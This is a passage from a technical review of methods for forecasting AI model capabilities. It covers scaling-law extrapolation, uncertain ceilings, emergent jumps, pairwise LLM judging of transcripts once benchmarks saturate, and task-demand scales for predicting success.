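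Kearns proposes a structured model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the scores with some measurement error. To compare it with observational scaling laws, he left out one task at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that task, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on a scale similar to logits, was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone.

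The gap between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task that involved working out when events happened. The results support using correlated scores rather than size alone, but do not show which of the two ways of extracting capabilities is better.

They also leave it unclear why the dominant factor disappeared. Kearns fitted another version that used the same logit-like scale but left out model size, and its three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost the same as in the structured model. The change of scale, which both versions share, is therefore the more likely reason.

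### Attainable scores for a given budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget may want to know the best score it can realistically reach. The average score of similar models is a poor guide, because developers differ in how well they handle post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the 98th percentile instead, the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. Their curve is

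score = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + bz)))

where z is the logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score and y₀ + L is the ceiling. To place the curve near the top of the data, the fitting procedure penalises it about 49 times as much for being a point too low as for being a point too high. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated attainable scores were 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

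Zhang and colleagues tested whether these curves last by fitting them to one period's models and applying them to the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is wide enough to allow 4% of models to beat the curve, twice as many as intended. It also allows a curve that is far too high, because the share can't exceed 100%. Their second measure, which penalises a curve for being too high, was about 21% lower for these curves than for a flat line that ignored compute.

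The test also covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it gives evidence that a curve can stay valid for several months, but not that it can predict results with more compute than anyone has used before. When Zhang and colleagues extracted principal components from their data, only the first rose clearly with compute. A compute budget may therefore help predict a model's general level of ability but be of little use for predicting its particular strengths.

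### The unknown ceiling

Every method that fits a levelling-off curve must assume or estimate where it levels off. Suppose models with capability scores of 0, 1 and 2 get 2%, 5% and 12% on a target benchmark. A forecaster fits the curve

score = K / (1 + exp(−(a + b × capability)))

once with a ceiling K of 100% and once with a ceiling of 80%. The first fit gives a = −3.89 and b = 0.95, and the second gives a = −3.67 and b = 0.96.

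| Capability score | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 48% | 44% |
| 5 | 70% | 61% |
| 8 | 98% | 79% |

The curves match all three observations to within a tenth of a percentage point, but their forecasts for a capability score of 8 differ by 19 points. Low scores are not enough to estimate the ceiling, *K*, because both curves are nearly exponential there and a small change in *a* offsets the change in *K*.

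A result at a capability score of 4 would not reliably distinguish the two curves either, because the standard error there is about 3.5 points on a 200-item benchmark, nearly as large as the gap between them. The choice of ceiling also determines whether the forecast contains a 95% reliability limit. Success reaches 95% at a capability score of about 7.2 if the ceiling is 100%, but never reaches it if the ceiling is 80%.

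Existing methods set the curve's ceiling differently. Ruan and colleagues let the curve's range vary somewhat, but in most of their experiments the best fit ran from 0% to 100%. Pimpale and colleagues assume a ceiling of 100% for percentage scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate the ceiling from the data, which works only if some models have come close to it. Otherwise, the forecaster needs other evidence, such as an audit of how many items are faulty.

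### Sudden jumps

Extrapolation would also fail if an ability appeared without warning. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that language models performed at about chance on some tasks until they reached a certain scale, then improved quickly. They called such abilities emergent. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric can create the jump.

A scoring rule that gives credit only for a completely correct answer has this effect, just as small errors on each move accounted for much of the steep drop on the Tower of Hanoi. If an answer has ten independent parts, the score rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and then 90% as accuracy on each part rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and then 99%.

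Small samples can make the jump look sharper. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of failing every item on a 100-item test, so it may score zero despite real progress. The early studies also tested few model sizes, and a steep but smooth curve looks like a step if no points fall on the steep part. Ruan and colleagues used more models and found smooth curves on the four tasks they examined. Using only models that scored slightly better than chance, they could often predict where performance would start to rise sharply.

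These results weaken the case for unpredictable jumps, but they don't make every jump harmless or easy to forecast. Someone who needs the whole answer to be right will still see a rapid change. The practical response is to forecast success on each part, check whether errors on different parts are independent, and then calculate the chance of a complete answer. If every model scores zero and the task has no parts to score, there is no trend to extrapolate.

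### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. Many count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examined this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks.

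Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 30% to the right option in a multiple-choice question and 25%, 25% and 20% to the others. It picks the right option and scores 1. A larger model assigns 38% to the right option but 42% to a wrong one, so it scores 0. The score has fallen even though the probability of the right answer has risen.

The probability that a model assigns to correct text tends to change smoothly with scale. Each step in converting that probability to a pass-or-fail score weakens the relationship with scale, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate in ways the trend for the right answer does not capture. Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but not if larger models tend to choose the same kinds of wrong option. The paper suggests that forecasters might find separate scaling laws for the wrong options'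 probabilities.

This explanation applies only to tests scored in this way, which include the BIG-Bench Hard tasks in Kearns's data, and not to tests in which a model writes a program or carries out a task.

### New training methods

The correlations in a score table come from the way developers trained past models. If a new method improves mathematics much more than general knowledge, the old relationship between the two will give poor forecasts.

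Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the start and end of their data, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A forecaster who knew only the model's size, or who assumed that the two scores would keep moving together, would have missed most of the gain in mathematics.

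General trends can shift too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Extending a straight line from the earlier data would have underestimated later scores by a growing margin.

Recent data improve predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided their models into three groups by release date and predicted the newest group from each of the other two. The middle group gave better predictions than the oldest. Forecasters can also watch for new models beating the old curve more often than expected, a sign that the curve needs refitting.

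A broken correlation may also mean that test questions have leaked into training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for this by predicting scores on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, from scores on an older mathematics test. They then compared models released before and after the competition. If questions had leaked, the later models should have scored higher than predicted. They did score slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

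### A forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for the beginning of 2026. They fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time and a logistic curve relating Elo rating to benchmark score.

They made two forecasts because the harness had a large effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their own simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. They forecast 54% using only results from the simple harness, and 87% when they also used the best public results.

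By the end of 2025, the best published scores were a little above 80%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The same model solved about 74% on the leaderboard where the benchmark's own team runs every model in the same minimal harness. This harness is not identical to Pimpale and colleagues' simple one, so the comparison with the 74% score is rough.

| Type of harness | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
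|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | about 74% | 20 points too low |
| Best public | 87% | about 81% | 6 points too high |

For the best harness, the forecast missed by less than the method's typical backtest error of 9.5 points. Part of the miss may come from assuming a ceiling of 100%, since the benchmark's flawed tests could put the real ceiling at about 84%, below the forecast.

The error for the simple harness was about twice the typical error. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because almost all their data came from models that predated the first reasoning models. A reasoning model can plan and check its work without a harness that prompts it to. This would explain why the gap between the two kinds of harness was only about 7 points, instead of the 33 the researchers had expected.

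Both forecasts were still more accurate than assuming no change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores at the time of the forecast, which would have been about 41 points too low for the simple harness and 19 points too low for the best one.

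## Using transcripts of solved tasks once scores are saturated

Extrapolation from benchmark scores works only while the scores differ between models. When a benchmark saturates, evaluators usually replace it with a harder one, which takes time and money to build. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the old benchmark can still be used to study other qualities, such as an agent's efficiency and reliability. The benchmark's transcripts may also help forecasters estimate ability beyond what the scores can measure, because models can reach the same correct answer in different ways.

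*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes some visual puzzles in which the worked examples leave only two plausible answers. A model that has missed the underlying rule will still be right about half the time. Its score counts these lucky answers as successes, but the rule the model wrote down shows that it did not understand the puzzle.

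*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether differences of this kind can predict how well models do on harder tasks.

### Design of the study

The researchers recreated saturation using past models, grouped by the half-year of their release. They predicted the abilities of one half-year's models (the targets) using models from the previous half-year (the references), whose abilities they treated as known. The main tests covered 16 targets, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, with seven or eight references each time. The tasks came from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

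In each domain, the researchers identified the three strongest reference models and counted an item as saturated if all three had solved it. They put the remaining items in a harder set. They sampled up to 100 of the saturated items, spread evenly over the range of difficulty, and collected each model's transcripts on them. They kept only transcripts with correct answers, so a prediction method had to base its predictions on how a model solved a task.

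Each model's true ability was measured by applying item response theory to its answers on the harder items alone. A good prediction therefore had to match a model's results on tasks that the prediction method was not given.

### Four methods and a baseline

The baseline gives every target the average ability of the references. The study compared it with four methods, each calibrated on the references:

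- **Text features.** A program measures 13 properties of each transcript, such as its length, the number of tool calls and how often the model corrects itself. A regression then relates these properties to ability.
- **Embeddings.** A separate model turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a regression relates those numbers to ability.
- **Absolute scoring.** A language model acting as a judge reads one transcript at a time and rates the ability of the model behind it from 1 to 10.
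- **Pairwise judging.** The judge reads two correct transcripts of the same task and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It sees every pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second position cancels out.

The judge was always one of the three strongest references. To test each candidate judge, the researchers left out each reference in turn and predicted its ability from the others. They chose the candidate that gave the smallest prediction errors.

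Pairwise judging needs a further step to turn verdicts into an ability. If the judge picks a model in w of n comparisons with another model, the smoothed log odds of a win are

ℓ = ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

The researchers first compared the references with one another. Since they knew the references' abilities, they could fit the judge's sensitivity, k, which is how much ℓ rises for each unit of difference in ability. They then compared each target with each reference:

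estimated ability of target = ability of reference + ℓ/k

Suppose the judge picks the target in 29 of 38 comparisons with a reference whose ability is 0.8. Then ℓ = ln(30/10) = 1.10. If k is 1.5, the target's estimated ability is 0.8 + 1.10/1.5 = 1.53. The final estimate is a weighted average over all references and benchmarks, with more weight on benchmarks where the verdicts follow ability closely. It also includes the baseline's prediction as a starting guess. If k is zero or negative, the benchmark is left out because the judge's preferences there don't favour the stronger model.

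### Results

The table gives the mean squared error of each method over the 16 targets.

| Domain | Baseline | Text features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
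| All domains | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had an overall error about 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. Its estimates were typically off by about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, an error of 0.5 units turns a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 62% or 38%, and an error of 1.2 units turns it into 77% or 23%.

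The other three methods did not significantly beat the baseline overall in the study's main test, which also penalises a method if its predictions for held-out references are unreliable. On squared error alone, embeddings and absolute scoring significantly beat the baseline, though by much less than pairwise judging. When the researchers tested each domain separately, the gain from pairwise judging was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

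Pairwise judging is also the most expensive method, at $55 to $105 for the models from each half-year, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. In coding and cybersecurity, using a tenth of the items cost about $6 and was enough to beat the baseline.

#### How much the fivefold gain means

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than those from the previous half-year. In coding, the early-2026 models had an average ability of about 1.3, and their references averaged about 0.3. A forecaster who knew the new average and assigned it to all eight models would have had a mean squared error of about 0.11, the same as pairwise judging in that period. (This comparison is rough, because the averages come from all the items and the judging error only from the harder ones.) The judges clearly detected that the new models were stronger, but their low error is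 weak evidence that they could rank the new models against one another. A trend line through earlier models' abilities would be harder to beat, but the study does not include one.

The gain also depends on how saturation is defined. Only the three strongest reference models had to solve an item for it to count as saturated, so weaker models still failed some of these items. When the researchers kept only the items that every reference and target model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. In coding it stayed low, at 19% of the baseline's, but in science it was 18% higher than the baseline's. Science transcripts are often short, so correct solutions to easy questions may look much alike, whereas two agents can take very different routes through the same coding task.

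In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between domains, the overall error was an estimated 42% of the baseline's (95% interval 20% to 93%). The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Reasoning and tool calls

The researchers removed one kind of content at a time to find which parts of a transcript the judges relied on. They used 40 items per domain for this, so the errors for complete transcripts differ slightly from those above.

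| Content removed | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Tool calls and their results | no tools used | no tools used | 0.17 | 0.79 |

Removing the reasoning from the transcripts raised the error three- to fourfold in science, coding and cybersecurity. In science, pairwise judging then did worse than the baseline. The increase in mathematics could have been due to chance (p = 0.40), even though reasoning made up more than 90% of the mathematics transcripts.

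Tool calls and their results made up about half the transcript text in both coding and cybersecurity, but removing them made results worse only in cybersecurity. Removing the models' ordinary messages made no significant difference in any domain.

The useful evidence was usually spread through the transcript. In coding, judges who saw only the first, middle or last third still beat the baseline. In cybersecurity, the last third was the only one that was enough to beat it.

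Transcripts from coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as those subjects' own transcripts did. But predictions of coding ability from mathematics transcripts had 18 times the error of predictions from coding transcripts.

### Failures in earlier periods

The researchers repeated the test in mathematics and science on earlier models, going back to early 2024. Pairwise judging did not improve on the baseline in four of the ten periods.

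| Domain and period | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Science, late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics, early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Mathematics, early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

In the first two cases, the errors match to two decimal places, probably because the comparisons carried so little weight that the estimates stayed close to the starting guess. In early 2026, showing the judge more mathematics items made its predictions worse. More data reduces random error, so this suggests a consistent bias in the judge's verdicts.

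#### The first reasoning models

The largest failure of pairwise judging came in early 2025, when five of the eight target models in mathematics were reasoning models. The late-2024 reference models, one of which was the judge, included no reasoning models. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a prediction 2.5 units too low gives an 8% chance of success on a task that the model would solve half the time.

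Hiding the long reasoning text from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37, and that drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.16), so the text was not the whole cause. The regression on text features did far worse, with an error of 578. A likely reason is that it had learned how length and reasoning relate to ability from models that wrote much less.

Testing a method on held-out references can't reveal this problem if all the references are of the old kind. The problem does not seem to come from the targets' strength alone. In the main tests, pairwise judging's error did not rise as targets moved further above the strongest reference, while the other three methods' errors did.

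Distance in time mattered more. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. Errors also grew when the targets were older than the references, which suggests that the error depends on how much the two groups differ, regardless of which is stronger. Forecasters should update their references every six months and be suspicious of a forecast when developers have changed how they train models.

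### Closed models with hidden reasoning

The main tests used open models, whose reasoning anyone can read, but the developers of most leading models hide their models' reasoning. Evaluators of agents therefore lose evidence they often rely on. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before it acts on them.

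*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* therefore tested pairwise judging on six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with every model's reasoning hidden. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, and on all eight open models from early 2026.

This test covered only coding, where judges can see the commands an agent runs and the code it writes even when its reasoning is hidden. The result may not hold for science, where hiding the reasoning made pairwise judging worse than the baseline even for open models. An outside evaluator using the method on a closed model's science transcripts would probably need the developer to share the reasoning.

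### The risk of rewarding style

A judge may pick the transcript that looks more impressive instead of the one with better reasoning. In one example from the study, two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a quantum system. The weaker model recalled a standard result, while the stronger one wrote out a proof. The judge chose the stronger model whichever transcript came first and praised its rigour, but missed a false statement in the proof. The verdict was right, but the judge based it on the presence of a proof rather than its correctness.

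Judges often miss such errors. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-5 found it 50% of the time on problems it could solve itself, and 16% of the time on problems it could not. The judges in the transcript study had solved every saturated item, so the 50% figure is more relevant to them.

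Length is the most obvious feature of style, and the evidence on it is mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges preferred expanded versions of answers to the originals, one preferred the shorter versions, and one was nearly neutral. A correlation across ordinary answers can miss a preference that appears when only the length changes. But length can't explain the main result of the transcript study, because predictions from text features that included length were much less accurate than the judge's.

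Other features of style still affect recent judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that five language models from 2026 hardly reacted to the order of two answers and marked down padding. But an emotional tone or an invented citation swayed them about as much as it had swayed two models from 2024. These judges had to choose the better answer, not the more capable model, so the size of the effect may differ for transcripts.

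Calibration gives some protection against a judge's stylistic preferences. If a judge favours a style unrelated to ability, its verdicts on the reference models will track ability less closely, and the benchmark will get little weight. If stronger reference models tend to write in that style, the preference helps the judge measure ability until a new model writes differently. Developers could also train a weak model to imitate the style, which would raise its estimated ability without making it better at hard tasks.

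Forecasters can check for this by rewriting correct transcripts in a different style, without changing the reasoning, and seeing whether the judge's verdicts change. They should rewrite the stronger model's transcript as well as the weaker one's. Lukassen and colleagues found that when a judge dislikes a feature, adding it to the worse answer makes the judge look more accurate, so the bias shows up only when the feature is in the better answer.

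## Matching task demands to a system's abilities

Transcripts of solved tasks can show how strong a model is in general, but two equally strong models may still fail on different tasks. A demand-based forecast tries to predict which ones by describing tasks and systems on the same scales. It has four steps:

1. Define a scale for each thing that can make a task hard, such as logical reasoning or medical knowledge, and describe every level in words.
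2. Rate a large set of test questions on every scale.
3. Run the system on those questions and estimate its level on each scale.
4. Rate a new task on the same scales and compare its demands with the system's levels.

The new task needs only a rating, so the method, unlike ordinary item response theory, works even if no system has ever attempted it.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two systems take a benchmark with scales from 0 to 5. Half the questions require only level 3 reasoning, and the other half require only level 3 knowledge. System A has an ability of 5 in reasoning and 1 in knowledge, and System B has the reverse. If success follows the logistic curve with a slope of 1, A's chance of answering a reasoning question correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−(5 − 3))), or 88%.

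| Task | Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, reasoning half | 3 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Benchmark, knowledge half | 0 | 3 | 12% | 88% |
| Whole benchmark | | | 50% | 50% |
| New task: a seating plan with many conditions | 4 | 0 | 73% | 5% |
| New task: a question about a rare drug reaction | 0 | 4 | 5% | 73% |

A will probably fail the drug question and B will probably fail the seating plan. Someone who knew only the benchmark scores would expect the two systems to do equally well on both new tasks.

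### Eighteen general scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models. Of its 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge.

The last two scales measure what makes a task harder without requiring more skill. Volume reflects how long the task would take a competent person. Ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but require no more skill at arithmetic. Atypicality reflects how unlikely the task is to have appeared online or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised it. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

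The levels run from 0 to 5+. To make them comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues aimed for roughly one person in 10^(*l* − 1) to answer a question at level *l* correctly, or about one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

#### Rating the questions

The group collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o then rated every question on all 18 scales, using a written description and three example tasks for each level.

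To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question, and discussed any large disagreements. Their consensus agreed with GPT-4o at an average of 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. The lowest value was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. Before their discussions, the human raters agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.83. People outside the project might interpret the scales differently.

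#### Estimating abilities

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from the early Babbage-002, which solved 10% of the questions, to OpenAI's o1, which solved 84%. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions at each level of that scale that had no higher demand on any other scale, and fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

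Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions, of which it solved 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Adding or removing other models would not change the ability either, but it can change capability dimensions extracted from score tables.

The profiles showed that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at picking out relevant information and answering social questions. The social result is less certain because only about 300 questions tested it.

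#### Predicting success

For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model. Each forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted success from a question's 19 numbers and did not use the ability profiles directly. They compared these forests with two predictors that used the question's text: a random forest based on embeddings, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict whether the tested model would succeed.

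The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. Calibration error is the typical gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate. If a predictor gives the model an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions and the model solves 75, the gap is 5 percentage points.

| Questions to predict | Measure | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
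|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | AUC-ROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 1.1 points | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Tasks left out of training | AUC-ROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 2.2 points | 4.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Benchmarks left out of training | AUC-ROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 3.7 points | 11.4 points | 12.1 points |

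On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separated successes from failures as well as the demand ratings did, but its probabilities were less accurate. The ratings had a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing.

That advantage was much smaller for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, demand ratings beat the fine-tuned model by an average of about 0.08 in AUC-ROC for the nine ordinary models, but by only about 0.02 for the six reasoning models. For o1, demand ratings scored 0.710 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.704. Since most leading models now reason before answering, the smaller figure is probably the better guide to current systems.

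The new benchmarks left out of training may also have closely resembled some of those used for it. The 20 benchmarks came from only nine papers, and several tested similar skills, such as reasoning about time.

Microsoft's summary of the study, *ADeLe*, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 preprint, the AUC-ROC for these two models was 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, but 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. If the 88% is an AUC-ROC, it does not mean that 88% of the forecasts were correct.

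### Black-box assessors and PredictaBoard

An assessor is a model trained to predict another model's success on individual inputs. The random forest is an assessor that uses demand ratings, which people can interpret. Black-box assessors, such as the fine-tuned model, use features that are hard to interpret.

Black-box assessors need no scales or ratings and can be useful on familiar kinds of task. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study in which a small assessor predicted nearly half of a larger model's failures before the larger model ran, which saved computing time. In another earlier study, assessors predicted success on more than 100 tasks better than the models' own confidence did. But black-box assessors generally do poorly on unfamiliar tasks, and those in both studies did poorly on new benchmarks.

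Fine-tuned assessors can also take longer to train. Fine-tuning the assessor took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while training the random forest on demand ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip. The four seconds don't include the time needed to rate the questions, and each new task must also be rated before the random forest can make a forecast.

PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, evaluates a language model together with a method of predicting its success. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 tasks, but no predictor can identify which ones. A second model solves 70, and a predictor can identify 65 of them without error. A user who can't accept any failures could give the second model 65 tasks and the first model none. PredictaBoard could also compare demand ratings with black-box assessors on the same questions, a use that Zhou and colleagues suggest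 for their own predictor.

### Measurement layouts and interacting demands

Many tasks make several demands at once, and a forecaster has to work out how they combine. In some tasks, a strong ability can make up for a weak one, as when someone recognises a friend by voice in the dark. In others, the weakest ability limits performance, so good spatial reasoning will not help a driver who has never learned to use the controls.

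A random forest learns such patterns from data but gives no explicit rule. A measurement layout does. It is a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each ability and narrows it using the system's results. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, used this formula for z, the logit of the chance of success:

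z = α − (1/τ) × ln[(1/K) × Σ exp(−τ(ability − demand))]

The sum covers the K scales on which the task makes any demand, and α is a constant that raises or lowers success on every task. The number τ controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula averages the gaps between ability and demand when τ is close to 0, and counts only the worst gap when τ is very large.

Suppose Systems A and B each draw up a safe timetable for a patient's medicines, which requires both reasoning and knowledge at level 3. Each system is two levels above one demand and two below the other. With α at 0, each system's chance of success is 50% if its strength fully compensates for its weakness, 21% if τ is 1, and 12% if only the weaker ability counts. The earlier benchmark can't show which forecast is right, because none of its questions required both abilities. Forecasters therefore need test questions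 that combine demands as the tasks they care about do.

Measurement layouts also give a range for each ability estimate, which stays wide if few questions test that ability. However, someone has to choose the combining rule, and a wrong choice can distort every forecast for tasks with several demands.

### The workplace study

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. They defined 18 abilities, including working memory, planning and understanding emotions, and assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the questions independently. The researchers dropped two abilities because the two models' scores for them hardly correlated, then merged the other 16 into eight groups of abilities that tended to occur in the same questions.

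#### Tests on simulated systems

The measurement layout was tested on 20 simulated systems with known abilities, to see how well it could recover those abilities from the simulated answers. With τ at 1, the correlation between true and estimated abilities averaged 0.84 over the eight groups, and the lowest was 0.76. Because the same formula was used to generate and analyse the answers, this shows that the method works if its assumptions are right, but not that real systems follow the formula.

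The simulation also showed that overall ability levels are hard to compare between systems, because raising all of a system's abilities by one level and lowering α by one gives exactly the same predictions. When each system had its own α, the method recovered relative strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92) but not overall levels (0.12). Using one α for all systems raised the correlation for overall levels to 0.98, but the simulated systems did share one α, and real systems may not. The problem matters less for forecasts, since the predicted probabilities are the same either way.

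#### Suitability for work

Prunty and colleagues then profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. All six were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, but weak in reasoning about objects and how to use them. The models differed most in planning and in combining information.

The researchers surveyed employees to find out what different kinds of work require, and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. A model's suitability for an activity was an average of the model's abilities, weighted by these points.

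Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and the order of the models changed little between activities. Most activities drew on similar abilities, and the models had similar strengths and weaknesses. The detailed profiles were therefore only slightly more useful than a general ranking for choosing among these six models.

The suitability scores are not chances of success, because how important an ability is differs from what level of it a task requires. Suppose employees give reasoning 70 points and knowledge 30 for a job that requires reasoning at level 1 and knowledge at level 4. System A's suitability score, the weighted average of its ability levels, is 3.8, and System B's is 2.2. But A's knowledge is three levels too low, while B meets both demands. If the weaker ability sets the limit, A has a 5% chance of success and B has a 50% chance. Prunty and colleagues recommend using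 the scores to choose what to pilot, and suggest that rating the demands of the work itself could turn the scores into forecasts.

### Missing scales

A forecast can't account for a demand that no scale measures. The scales in both studies cover text questions and measure little of what a model needs to use tools, navigate or work on a long project. The workplace study also tested models without the harness they often have in practice, and a harness can make up for an ability the model lacks. For example, if a program keeps track of where things are, the model has less need to.

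Comparing questions that have the same ratings but come from different benchmarks can reveal a missing scale. If a model solves 80% of these questions in one benchmark and 40% in another, something the scales don't measure probably affects the result.

### Ratings by a language model

Errors in the ratings carry over into every forecast, and general agreement between raters can hide them. In the workplace study, the two language models agreed to within one level on at least 74% of the questions for every ability the researchers kept, but their rank correlation was as low as 0.38 for some abilities. When most questions are at level 1 or 2, raters can give similar scores without agreeing on which questions are harder. Averaging their ratings reduces errors specific to one rater, but not errors they share.

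Difficulty ratings might also reflect which tasks are hard for the rater itself. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rater, and on familiar tasks its success was also the easiest to predict. But both text-based predictors also did best on GPT-4o, so its own ratings are unlikely to be the main reason.

The ratings describe what a task requires of people, but a model may solve it differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning while a model may rely more on patterns from its training data.

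### Tasks harder than any rated question

The scales used by Zhou and colleagues group everything from level 5 up into one top level, so their random forest can't distinguish a level 5 task from one that should be at level 7. The best models still solved many questions at the top level. To fit the ability curves, the researchers assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20 and gave this point half the total weight. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption.

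In the workplace study, no question reached level 5 on any of the eight merged abilities, and few reached level 4. Zhou and colleagues propose a second scale, from 5 to 10+, for questions now at the top. That scale would need new questions that the strongest models fail.

### Between correlation and mechanism

A correlational forecast might predict that System A will fail the drug question because similar systems failed similar questions. A demand-based forecast gives a more specific reason, that A does not know enough about drugs. Adding the missing facts to the prompt tests this explanation, because it lowers the knowledge demand but leaves the rest of the task the same. If A still fails, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

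Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, but their prediction results show only that success varies with the ratings. Part of that pattern has little to do with skill, since volume, atypicality and unguessability alone predicted success fairly well in the 2026 supplement. Changing one demand at a time would give stronger evidence about causes.

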